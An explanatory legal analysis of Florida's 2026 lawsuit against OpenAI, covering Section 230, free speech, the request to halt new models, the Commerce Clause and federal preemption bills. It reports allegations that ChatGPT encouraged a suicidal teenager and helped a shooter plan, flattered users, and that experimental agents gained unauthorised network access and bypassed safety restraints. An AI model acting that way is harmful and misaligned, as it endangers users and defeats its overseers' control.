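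OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT depends on other people at every stage, because it learned from text that others wrote, responds to what users type, and, in newer versions, searches the web. This argument is strongest for web search. If ChatGPT quoted a dangerous drug dose from a website and linked to the page, OpenAI could compare itself to a search engine. The comparison fails for the farewell note that ChatGPT allegedly helped Adam Raine write, because no website contained that note.

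Even if OpenAI won this argument, Section 230 would not block several of Florida's claims, because they concern OpenAI's own advertisements and its own decisions about how much testing to do and whether to collect children's data. The defence matters mainly for the negligence, product liability and nuisance claims, and only to the extent that they blame OpenAI for the content of an answer.

A Section 230 defense would also conflict with a claim that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own protected speech, because OpenAI would have to argue under the statute that the answers are somebody else's information. It can avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did when Megan Garcia sued it.

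### The *Garcia* ruling on chatbot output

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had mainly talked to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and argued that Garcia wanted to restrict "the public's right to receive protected speech". *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), from George Mason University, quotes that passage.

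In an order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway first considered whose rights were at stake. She noted that a chatbot has none because it is not a person, but she let the company assert the rights of its users. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict what the company could supply to its customers.

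The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It pointed out that courts protect video games and social media, but Conway found this inadequate and wanted to know how a chatbot resembled them. Video games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. In her view, the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

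Conway relied mainly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett thought a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide which ones those are, because then perhaps no person has chosen a message. Conway thought Character Technologies' chatbots were closer to the second example, and she was "not prepared to hold" at such an early stage of the lawsuit that their output was speech.

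Her ruling mostly postponed the question, and OpenAI has a good reply to her reasoning. Barrett was discussing whether a platform expresses itself, while Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to read. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist publications from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. A Florida judge could follow that case and protect ChatGPT's answers based on the rights of the people who read them.

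Free-speech groups wanted a higher court to consider the matter quickly, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported an early appeal by Character Technologies in a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE sees both civil liability and government regulation as possible threats to speech. Uthmeier's suit involves both, since a government is seeking damages and orders about how a chatbot behaves. No appeals court ruled on the question before Garcia's case settled.

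Conway's distinction between defects in the app and the ideas its characters expressed may be more useful to Florida. She noted that courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She also discussed a Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver said the company's app had distracted the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not the ideas it conveyed.

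The same distinction reduces the First Amendment problem. Awarding damages because a chatbot expressed a harmful idea would regulate the idea, which a court avoids if it instead regulates a feature of the software, for example by ordering the company to check users' ages.

### The lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting

OpenAI has made a free speech argument in another case about some of the same events as Florida's. Vandana Joshi filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026, three weeks before Uthmeier sued. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people killed in the shooting at Florida State University.

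Joshi's claims overlap heavily with the state's. News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) lists negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn among them. She adds wrongful death and negligent entrustment, a claim used, for example, against someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the gunman's beliefs and told him how many deaths would usually attract national news coverage. She says OpenAI should have built a system to flag such conversations so that someone could alert the police.

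In its motion to dismiss, which Law360 reported in September, OpenAI denied that it had a duty to warn. Joshi's lawyers had expected the company to invoke Section 230 and answered that defence in their complaint. By October the parties were also arguing about the First Amendment, which Joshi says cannot protect OpenAI's conduct.

Her use of the word "conduct" matters because a claim that OpenAI gave the gunman information is about speech, while a claim that it failed to act on signs of a planned attack is about how it managed its service. The second claim avoids much of the free-speech problem but requires proof that OpenAI had a duty to monitor conversations and report them.

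Another suit over the shooting, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, followed in the same court in July and also names Altman. A federal ruling on free speech in either case would not bind the judge in Highlands County, but it would be the most relevant precedent available because it would concern the same chatbot and some of the same conversations.

### How far the First Amendment protects OpenAI

The strength of a free-speech defence depends on which of Florida's claims OpenAI uses it against. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, so the defence hardly affects the claim that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's safety. Fraud is also unprotected, if Florida can prove it. OpenAI could still argue that slogans about its mission to benefit humanity are opinions, which a court cannot judge true or false.

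Existing federal law is also fairly unlikely to block Count IV, because a parental-consent rule restricts what a company collects from a child more than what the child can read.

Federal law is much more likely to block the claims about ChatGPT's answers. In 1977 Ronny Zamora, a 15-year-old in Miami Beach, killed his elderly neighbour. He and his parents later sued the three big television networks, saying that years of violent programmes had made him do it. A federal judge in Miami dismissed the case in *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), partly because such liability would let courts decide what broadcasters may show. OpenAI can similarly argue that a jury should not decide what a chatbot may discuss.

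Florida can distinguish *Zamora*, because the networks broadcast the same programmes to everyone, while ChatGPT allegedly answered one man's questions about his own gun and the busiest time at a student union. *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) is a closer comparison. A hired killer murdered three people with the help of a manual for contract killers, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a lawsuit by the victims' families. But the publisher conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended to help a killer, so *Rice* supports Florida only if a court extends it to companies that were careless.

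The suicide cases fall between the two. The Supreme Court protects speech that advocates breaking the law unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Encouraging a particular teenager to kill himself is further from public debate than a television drama. But a court would still have to decide whose intent matters when a model writes the words.

The claims about ChatGPT's design are harder to classify. An age check or a warning before a child's first conversation looks like an ordinary safety feature. Courts have let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, which would help Florida defend a mandatory warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida calls ChatGPT's tendency to agree with people a design feature that keeps users talking, but a judge could not order OpenAI to remove it without affecting what ChatGPT says.

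An order barring ChatGPT from using "I" would face the same difficulty. A government can forbid deception, but this order would restrict a style of writing that probably deceives few people. A notice that ChatGPT is not human, like the one in DeSantis's failed bill, would interfere less.

The September request to keep minors off ChatGPT is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because children have First Amendment rights and the state had not proved that the games harmed them. Florida's request is broader than California's law, which covered only violent games, because it would keep minors from using ChatGPT for anything, including help with algebra as well as questions about self-harm.

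## The request to halt development of new models

On 28 September 2026, less than a month after the case returned to the Highlands County court, Uthmeier asked for a pretrial order barring OpenAI from developing new AI models unless outsiders had approved its safety measures. He also asked for five narrower pretrial restraints on ChatGPT.

Halting development of new models would restrict engineering work in California, while the narrower restraints mostly concern how OpenAI treats people in Florida. This makes the halt the hardest restraint to justify under both Florida's rules on injunctions and the US Constitution.

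### What Florida asked for

Stan and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* describe the restraints, which would normally last until the case ended or the judge lifted them:

- *New models.* OpenAI could not develop them without independent safety guardrails and a third party's approval.
- *Minors.* OpenAI could not let minors in Florida use ChatGPT.
- *Young children's data.* OpenAI could not collect data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards.
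- *Advertising.* OpenAI could not misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy.
- *Human-like language.* ChatGPT could not imitate a person, for instance by using first-person language.
- *Long conversations.* ChatGPT could not prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The request covers Altman as well as the company, Law360 reported, so he could personally face penalties for contempt of court if he disobeyed an order.

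Some of the requested restraints repeat what the state already sought in a final judgment, such as parental consent and honest advertising. The ban on minors goes beyond the complaint's demand for parental consent and would make the rule on young children's data largely redundant in Florida. But the judge can grant some restraints and refuse others, so the state could still get the data rule if the judge refused the ban.

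Free Press Journal describes the advertising restraint as a ban on promoting ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, which could stop OpenAI from publicising a good result on an accuracy test. A ban on misrepresentation would still let the company make claims it could prove.

### The evidence

Much of the new evidence concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) described the incident when it subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

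Uthmeier also cited an attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers, and attempted hacks of US government websites. In another incident, an agent got into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia.

OpenAI had acknowledged that its models bypassed safety restraints in several of these cases, according to Walker and Lotz. That helps Florida, because a court can generally use a company's own statements against it. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but the report has limited value as evidence because news reports are usually hearsay. Most of the incidents investigated by then were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some involved Anthropic's models.

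The evidence on children dates from 2025, when staff at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies as harmful. Uthmeier quoted a researcher from the group who said of ChatGPT's protections for minors, "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." OpenAI introduced parental controls shortly after the tests, so the state will need newer ones to show how ChatGPT responds to children now.

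Uthmeier also used the AI industry's own warnings. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposted part of an Ars Technica report, listed three of them:

- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, said there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.
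- OpenAI published an essay, "An Alien Mind", that called for enforced slowdowns in the most advanced AI development if necessary.
- About 1,300 employees of AI companies made a similar call in an open letter.

Uthmeier concluded from such statements that OpenAI had publicly endorsed the injunction. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he wrote in the motion. He was alluding to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In a video about the request, Uthmeier invited Altman to support it if Altman "meant what he said about slowing down".

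Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

Even his 2023 position does not amount to consent, because a company can support a national law that also binds its competitors and still oppose a county court's order that binds only itself. A warning about future AI also does not prove that OpenAI has broken Florida law. The statements are more useful for showing that the danger is real, because OpenAI will struggle to dismiss a risk as far-fetched when one of its directors has described it.

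### Florida's test for a temporary injunction

A Florida judge can grant a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it shows four things:

1. It has a substantial likelihood of winning the case.
2. It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. It has no adequate legal remedy, which usually means that money paid later would not put things right.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

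A government enforcing a law doesn't have to prove all four requirements for an injunction, as a private company would. In *P.M. Realty v. City of Tampa* (2000), a Florida appeals court said that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its general power to protect public health, safety and welfare), judges presume irreparable harm and don't consider whether other remedies are available. For example, a city that wants to close a nightclub for breaking the zoning code doesn't have to show that the harm to neighbours is irreparable.

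Uthmeier therefore mainly has to prove that he is likely to win and that the order would serve the public. But the presumption should help him only where he is enforcing a statute, primarily FDUTPA. It probably does not extend to the negligence or product liability claims, where the state is suing under the same rules as an injured customer.

Federal judges have become less willing to relax the test for an injunction when the government is the plaintiff. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the federal labour board was considering the case of workers Starbucks had fired during a union campaign, and it sought an injunction requiring the company to rehire them in the meantime. The Supreme Court held that the board had to meet the ordinary test. The decision interprets federal law, so the judge in Highlands County does not have to follow it, but OpenAI could cite it as a reason to read the Florida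 presumption narrowly.

### The ban on minors

Florida has a reasonable case that OpenAI treated children unfairly by letting them use ChatGPT without effective age checks or their parents' knowledge. Its case for halting development of new models is weaker. If the violation is a lack of age checks and parental consent, a judge could order OpenAI to introduce them. FDUTPA does not prohibit a company from offering a chatbot to a 17-year-old whose parents approve.

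Uthmeier could answer that only a complete ban on minors will protect children as long as OpenAI cannot identify them. But OpenAI would also have to identify minors to enforce a ban. If it had reliable age checks, it could apply milder limits instead, such as blocking conversations about self-harm.

The presumption of irreparable harm would help the state here, and the state's evidence about suicides makes the harm easy to understand. The public interest is less clear, because a ban would protect some vulnerable teenagers but take a study aid from many others, including those whose parents have set up OpenAI's existing controls. The judge would also have to consider the free-speech objection, because a state is unlikely to win an order that the First Amendment forbids.

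OpenAI may also ask why the matter became urgent in September when children had been using ChatGPT for years. The state has a fair explanation for part of the delay, because OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, which stopped proceedings in Highlands County from early July.

### The restraint on new models

The requested halt to new models fits Florida's statutes poorly. FDUTPA covers unfair and deceptive acts in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. Selling ChatGPT subscriptions clearly fits that definition, but it is much harder to argue that training a model inside a company does, before anyone has decided whether to sell it.

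FDUTPA also lets the attorney general sue someone who is "likely to violate" it, and a judge may place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future business. Uthmeier could argue that OpenAI will probably release its next model without adequate testing, as he says it did with GPT-4o. But that argument supports restrictions on releasing models in Florida, not on developing them.

Uthmeier relies heavily on public nuisance instead. He called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and argued that only "the grace of the Almighty" had so far kept one of its agents from damaging a water supply or a power grid. Nuisance law fits this argument better because it can cover a dangerous activity as well as a sale. If a factory stores explosives beside a school, for instance, a court can intervene before an explosion.

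The Florida statute that lets the attorney general sue over nuisances was written for physical places. It refers to another statute, which covers any "building, booth, tent, or place" that harms a community's health. The state would have to persuade the judge that this wording covers software, or rely on older nuisance law made by judges.

The complaint is another obstacle. Uthmeier filed it on 1 June, before the Hugging Face incident, and did not ask for any limit on developing models. Florida courts generally do not grant relief on matters that a plaintiff has not raised in the pleadings. Uthmeier could amend the complaint, but any new federal issue would let OpenAI try again to move the case to federal court.

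An injunction must also describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, so that the defendant knows how to obey. To base an order on Uthmeier's phrase, "third-party approved safety guardrails", a judge would have to specify who the third party was, what standard it should apply and whether a minor update to an existing model counted as a new one. A legislature could create an agency to answer such questions, but a trial judge would have to choose an expert and supervise the work.

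The public-interest argument depends on how seriously the judge takes the risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI's next model might disable a power grid, a delay of some months is a minor harm by comparison. But the order would restrain only OpenAI, and Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers could still build equally capable systems. It would protect Floridians from one source of the danger, while OpenAI could lose customers and researchers to its competitors. Plaintiffs who win a temporary injunction usually have to post a bond to cover such losses in case the order proves wrong, but Florida judges can excuse the state from doing so.

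OpenAI's decision to slow down complicates the argument further. Shortly before Uthmeier filed the motion, the company paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only after adding safeguards and improving alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Free Press Journal also carried a report that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

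OpenAI can argue that these decisions make an order unnecessary. Uthmeier can reply that the company could resume whenever it judged its own safeguards adequate, and that he is asking for someone else to make that judgment.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Halting development of new models might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state interference with interstate trade, even if Florida law allowed it. OpenAI can raise this as a defence in the Highlands County case.

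The doctrine has covered three kinds of state action: discrimination against other states' businesses, excessive burdens on interstate trade, and control of business outside the state. The Supreme Court treated each kind differently in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens.

**Discrimination.** In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on importing waste from other states, because that waste was no more harmful than New Jersey's own. In *Ross*, the Court kept the rule against discriminating against out-of-state commerce and called it the core of the doctrine. The pork producers conceded that California treated farmers in every state alike.

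Arguing that Florida discriminates against out-of-state companies would also be a weak defence for OpenAI. FDUTPA applies equally to Florida businesses, and the state is not trying to help a local chatbot company. The order would not cover other Californian companies, which suggests that Uthmeier has not singled out OpenAI for being based outside Florida.

Courts can strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court sided with a melon grower. An Arizona official had ordered the company to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California. Complying would have cost about $200,000, and the main benefit was that the boxes would carry Arizona's name.

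*Ross* weakened this test without ending it. Three justices thought that judges could not sensibly weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit such as better treatment of pigs. Six justices kept the test, but two of them found that the producers had not alleged a serious enough burden, so the producers lost 5–4.

The producers wanted a nearly automatic ban on state laws whose practical effect was to control conduct in other states. They relied on cases such as *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which Connecticut had made brewers promise to charge no more there than in neighbouring states. All nine justices rejected such a ban, recognising that many ordinary state laws change behaviour elsewhere. The majority read the older price cases as being about protectionism.

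The majority still recognised limits on states' reach. It distinguished the case before it from *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law that let the state block a company takeover even if no shareholder lived in Illinois. The majority described that law as directly regulating out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to Illinois. The justices also acknowledged that other parts of the Constitution limit how far one state's authority extends into another's territory.

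*BMW v. Gore* (1996), which involved a general law like Florida's, illustrates those other limits. An Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. The jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which seemed to reflect similar sales across the country, many of them legal where they took place. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could protect its own consumers but could not punish BMW to change its lawful conduct in other states. It added that a jury's award exercises state power just as a statute does, and the same reasoning applies to a judge's injunction.

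### Florida users compared with development in California

A rule about Florida users resembles California's pork law. Under that law, an Iowa farmer could keep using small pens for pork sold in other states. Similarly, OpenAI could add age checks or extra warnings for Floridians while keeping its usual settings for Texans. It could also avoid the rule by leaving Florida.

OpenAI could not avoid an order to halt development of new models by promising never to offer them in Florida. The order would still bar its engineers in San Francisco from building them.

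| | Rule for Florida users | Order on model development |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI would change | Accounts and settings in Florida | Engineering work in California |
| Whether it could comply by leaving Florida | Yes | No |
| Who would feel the direct effect | Floridians | Users everywhere |
| Closest Supreme Court case | *National Pork Producers v. Ross* | *Edgar v. MITE* and *BMW v. Gore* |

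The burden is also much greater. Checking ages in one state costs money but doesn't affect the rest of the business. Halting new models would delay products for customers in every state and abroad, while a judge applying *Pike* would weigh only the benefits to Florida. Uthmeier answers that those benefits could include the survival of Floridians. If the judge believed that, the balance would favour the state, so the result might depend less on doctrine than on whether the state could prove the danger.

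Florida's best response to the objection about territory is that conduct in one state can cause harm in another. Early in the twentieth century, fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee were killing forests and crops in Georgia. Georgia sued, and in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia was entitled to an injunction. An attack on an Orlando hospital by an AI agent that had left a network in California would be a modern equivalent.

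The comparison only partly supports Florida's case. The fumes were already reaching Georgia, whereas none of the agent incidents that Stan and Walker and Lotz describe involved an identified victim in Florida. Georgia also sued in the US Supreme Court, which could be neutral between two states, while Florida wants one of its own courts to apply Florida law.

In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), Vermont landowners sued over pollution from a paper mill on the New York side of Lake Champlain. The Supreme Court held that they could sue under New York's nuisance law but not Vermont's, because applying Vermont's law would let Vermont set standards for a New York mill. The decision rested on the federal Clean Water Act, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI, so it does not settle Florida's case. But it illustrates the problem with letting every affected state regulate the same source.

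*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in a separate state court. Iowa brought a claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. If two courts approved different guardrails, OpenAI might be unable to build one model that satisfied both.

The Supreme Court considered a simpler conflict between state rules in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver would have had to change them between the two states. The Court struck down the Illinois rule. A trucking company could have complied with both rules by changing mudguards, but OpenAI cannot train the same model in two incompatible ways.

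A judge who took the danger seriously could avoid most of these objections with a narrower order. It could bar OpenAI from releasing a new model *in Florida* until an independent expert had approved its safeguards, without restricting development. OpenAI might decide to meet the standard everywhere rather than withhold new models from a large state, but *Ross* allows that kind of indirect influence. The order would still not protect Florida from an experimental agent that escaped during testing in California.

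An order about Florida accounts would also be easier to enforce. If OpenAI defied it, the judge could impose fines and collect them from the company's business in the state. A temporary order against work in San Francisco would be harder to enforce there, because California's courts generally have to honour other states' final judgments but not their temporary orders.

Congress could settle the constitutional question either way, because the dormant Commerce Clause applies only where Congress has not decided the matter. It could authorise states to control model development or, as the White House proposed in March, reserve that power for the federal government.

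### OpenAI's response and the status of the request

OpenAI did not accept Uthmeier's invitation to support the motion. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called for industry-wide rules and told Walker and Lotz that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". His statement contained no legal argument, but both points could support one. Florida would find it harder to prove an emergency if OpenAI is already improving its safeguards, and an order against one company would be a poor remedy for an industry-wide risk.

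No hearing, ruling or appeal on the request was on record by early December 2026, more than two months after Uthmeier filed it. The Florida court had therefore not barred OpenAI from developing new models or offering ChatGPT to minors.

The judge will probably have to hear evidence before granting a temporary injunction, since OpenAI disputes the state's account. Florida's appeal rules let either side challenge that decision without waiting for a trial. The Sixth District Court of Appeal could then become the first appeals court to decide whether a state judge may restrict the development of an AI model in another state.

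## Bills in Congress that would override state AI law

The federal government could end Florida's lawsuit outright only through a statute. Since May 2025, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would override state AI laws, but none has passed both chambers. The proposals whose text is public would leave most of Florida's claims intact, including those about deceptive advertising. They are more likely to block the state's request to halt new models, because they would reserve some control over AI development for the federal government.

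### Three drafting choices

A federal statute's effect on Florida's case would depend on which state laws it overrode, which ones its savings clause preserved, and whether it applied to pending lawsuits.

How much state law a bill overrides can depend on a few words. A bar on state laws "relating to" AI might block even FDUTPA, as the airline statute blocked general consumer laws in *Morales*. A narrower bar on state rules about safety audits would barely affect FDUTPA. All ten of Uthmeier's claims rest on general law, so a savings clause for general law would protect most of his case.

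Congress has ended pending lawsuits by statute before. In 2000 New York City sued gun makers for public nuisance and asked a federal judge to order changes in how they sold guns. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against the industry over crimes committed with its products and told courts to dismiss pending cases immediately. The act still allowed some suits over violations of laws "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and the city argued that New York's general nuisance statute was such a law. In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), a federal appeals court disagreed and ordered the case dismissed.

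If a statute doesn't mention pending cases, courts presume that it doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), but it also said that judges can apply a new law when deciding whether to issue an order about future conduct. Florida might therefore keep its claim for penalties over old advertisements but lose its request for an injunction. If the statute forbade states to "enforce" certain laws, OpenAI could argue that continuing the lawsuit at all is enforcement.

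### The failures of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. State attorneys general objected that it would limit their ability to act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped shape AI policy in the House, called their claims unfounded and said states could still enforce traditional consumer protection law, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025).

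The wording largely supported him. It exempted general laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology, which would have covered a suit over false advertising and probably one over a defective product. An order that could apply only to an AI developer would have been much harder to fit within the exemption.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) attributes the vote to media scrutiny and opposition in both parties. House Republican leaders later tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out in December, and Trump signed his order within days.

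The ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The main proposals of 2026 would instead combine preemption with federal safety rules.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, three days after Uthmeier sued, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana supported it, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

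The draft would have required large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits twice a year. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the ban did not cover laws of general applicability or what happens after a model's release. The law firm concluded that state rules on companion chatbots would survive.

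Trahan's office named some of the laws that would not, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office described the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call found no such distinction in the draft itself (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected the bar to apply more broadly. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting its training goals and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he argued that courts would consider what a state law does in practice, regardless of what the state calls it.

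Bullock relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. A federal statute prevented states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California said it was regulating only sales, but the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, so the federal statute overrode it. By the same reasoning, Bullock thought, the draft might override a child-safety law for chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

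That argument threatens some of Florida's design claims more than others. OpenAI can add an age check to ChatGPT accounts without changing the underlying model. But ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users comes partly from training, so a verdict against that tendency might force OpenAI to change how it develops models. Florida would reply that product liability law also applies to other products, such as ladders, so it falls under the exemption for general law. That is probably right, since a law doesn't "specifically" regulate AI development just because an AI company has broken it.

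The request to halt new models is a closer question, and either side could win. Nuisance law is general, but an injunction against training the next version of ChatGPT would regulate only AI development. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a heart catheter that had burst during surgery. Congress had barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices, and the Supreme Court held that a duty imposed through an injury lawsuit counts as a requirement. OpenAI could argue that the injunction is likewise a state rule in its own right, while Florida would point to the exemption.

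The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Bullock praised the draft's federal safety rules as the best yet proposed but thought the breadth of its preemption made it harmful overall.

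### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded by narrowing the preemption. On 23 July, they and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the most advanced models. Franklin's district includes Highlands County, where Florida's case is pending.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, prevents states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

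- *Disclosure.* States could not make developers reveal how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.
- *Outside review.* States could not require audits or certification related to catastrophic risks, or make a developer get someone's approval before it develops or releases a model.
- *Incident reporting.* States could not require reports of safety incidents such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

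The bill's main targets are the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would preempt less state law than the June draft, but its preemption section has no expiry date, while the draft's bar would have lasted three years.

The savings clause is favorable to Florida. It would preserve general laws that "do not target" AI developers, as well as state laws that protect minors from AI, including rules on age checks, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm. States could also use consumer protection law to regulate how businesses deploy AI, provided they put no obligations on developers about training, testing or release.

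**Deceptive advertising.** OpenAI would be very unlikely to defeat these claims with the bill. A requirement that advertisements be truthful is neither new nor aimed at AI developers. The disclosure area also covers only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's slogans about safety for teenagers concern other dangers.

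The **defective design** claims would also survive, because none of the deaths in Florida's complaint was part of an incident on that scale, and the bill does not override state duties to design a product safely. The bill would not block the negligence claim over GPT-4o either, because a duty to test carefully is different from a duty to hire an outside auditor or publish the results.

Another part of the bill strengthens this reading. It would make licensed auditors immune from state and federal lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct in federal court. The sponsors evidently knew how to remove liability under state law, but they did not write a similar immunity for developers.

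Uthmeier wants a court order requiring third-party approval of new models. The bill would bar states from requiring something very similar, and it expressly covers an "order" as well as a law. Florida could argue that it is only enforcing general nuisance law, but OpenAI would probably win this argument because an injunction written for one AI company targets an AI developer in a way that nuisance law does not.

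An order that required approval only for releases in Florida would have the same problem, because the bill also covers approval for release. Florida's best alternative would be to tie the review to children's safety, which the savings clause protects. An expert could then check how a model talks to a 14-year-old about suicide, for example, but not whether it might attack a power grid.

The preemption clause might not cover a complete ban on new models, because a ban would involve no disclosure, outside review or incident report. OpenAI would then have to argue that the ban obstructed the bill's system for stopping dangerous models.

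Under that system, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Only federal judges in Washington, D.C., could review the orders.

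The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That provision doesn't mention states, so it would not by itself stop a Florida judge from restricting a model. OpenAI could still argue that Congress had given the decision to one national official, who had to justify it with evidence and keep it under review. *Geier*, the airbag case, would help the company because the Supreme Court applied conflict preemption in that case even though the federal statute had a savings clause.

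The bill does not mention pending lawsuits. Under *Landgraf*, that omission would matter most for the injunction, which concerns what OpenAI does next.

The bill would also let state attorneys general, including Uthmeier, sue developers that broke its disclosure or audit rules. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with FDUTPA's maximum of $10,000 per violation. But a state could not start a case over violations that the US attorney general was already pursuing against the same company, and a later federal suit would pause the state's case. These limits apply only to suits under the bill, not to Florida's existing case.

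Supporters gave different reasons for backing the FRONTIER Act. Peters wanted to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork", while Franklin liked that the bill spared smaller companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Subramanyam called the danger from advanced models "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass. Nat Purser, policy director at the AI auditing institute AVERI, had worried about the June draft but welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

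Carson acknowledged the improvements but still objected to the preemption clause. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, his group, ARI, also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

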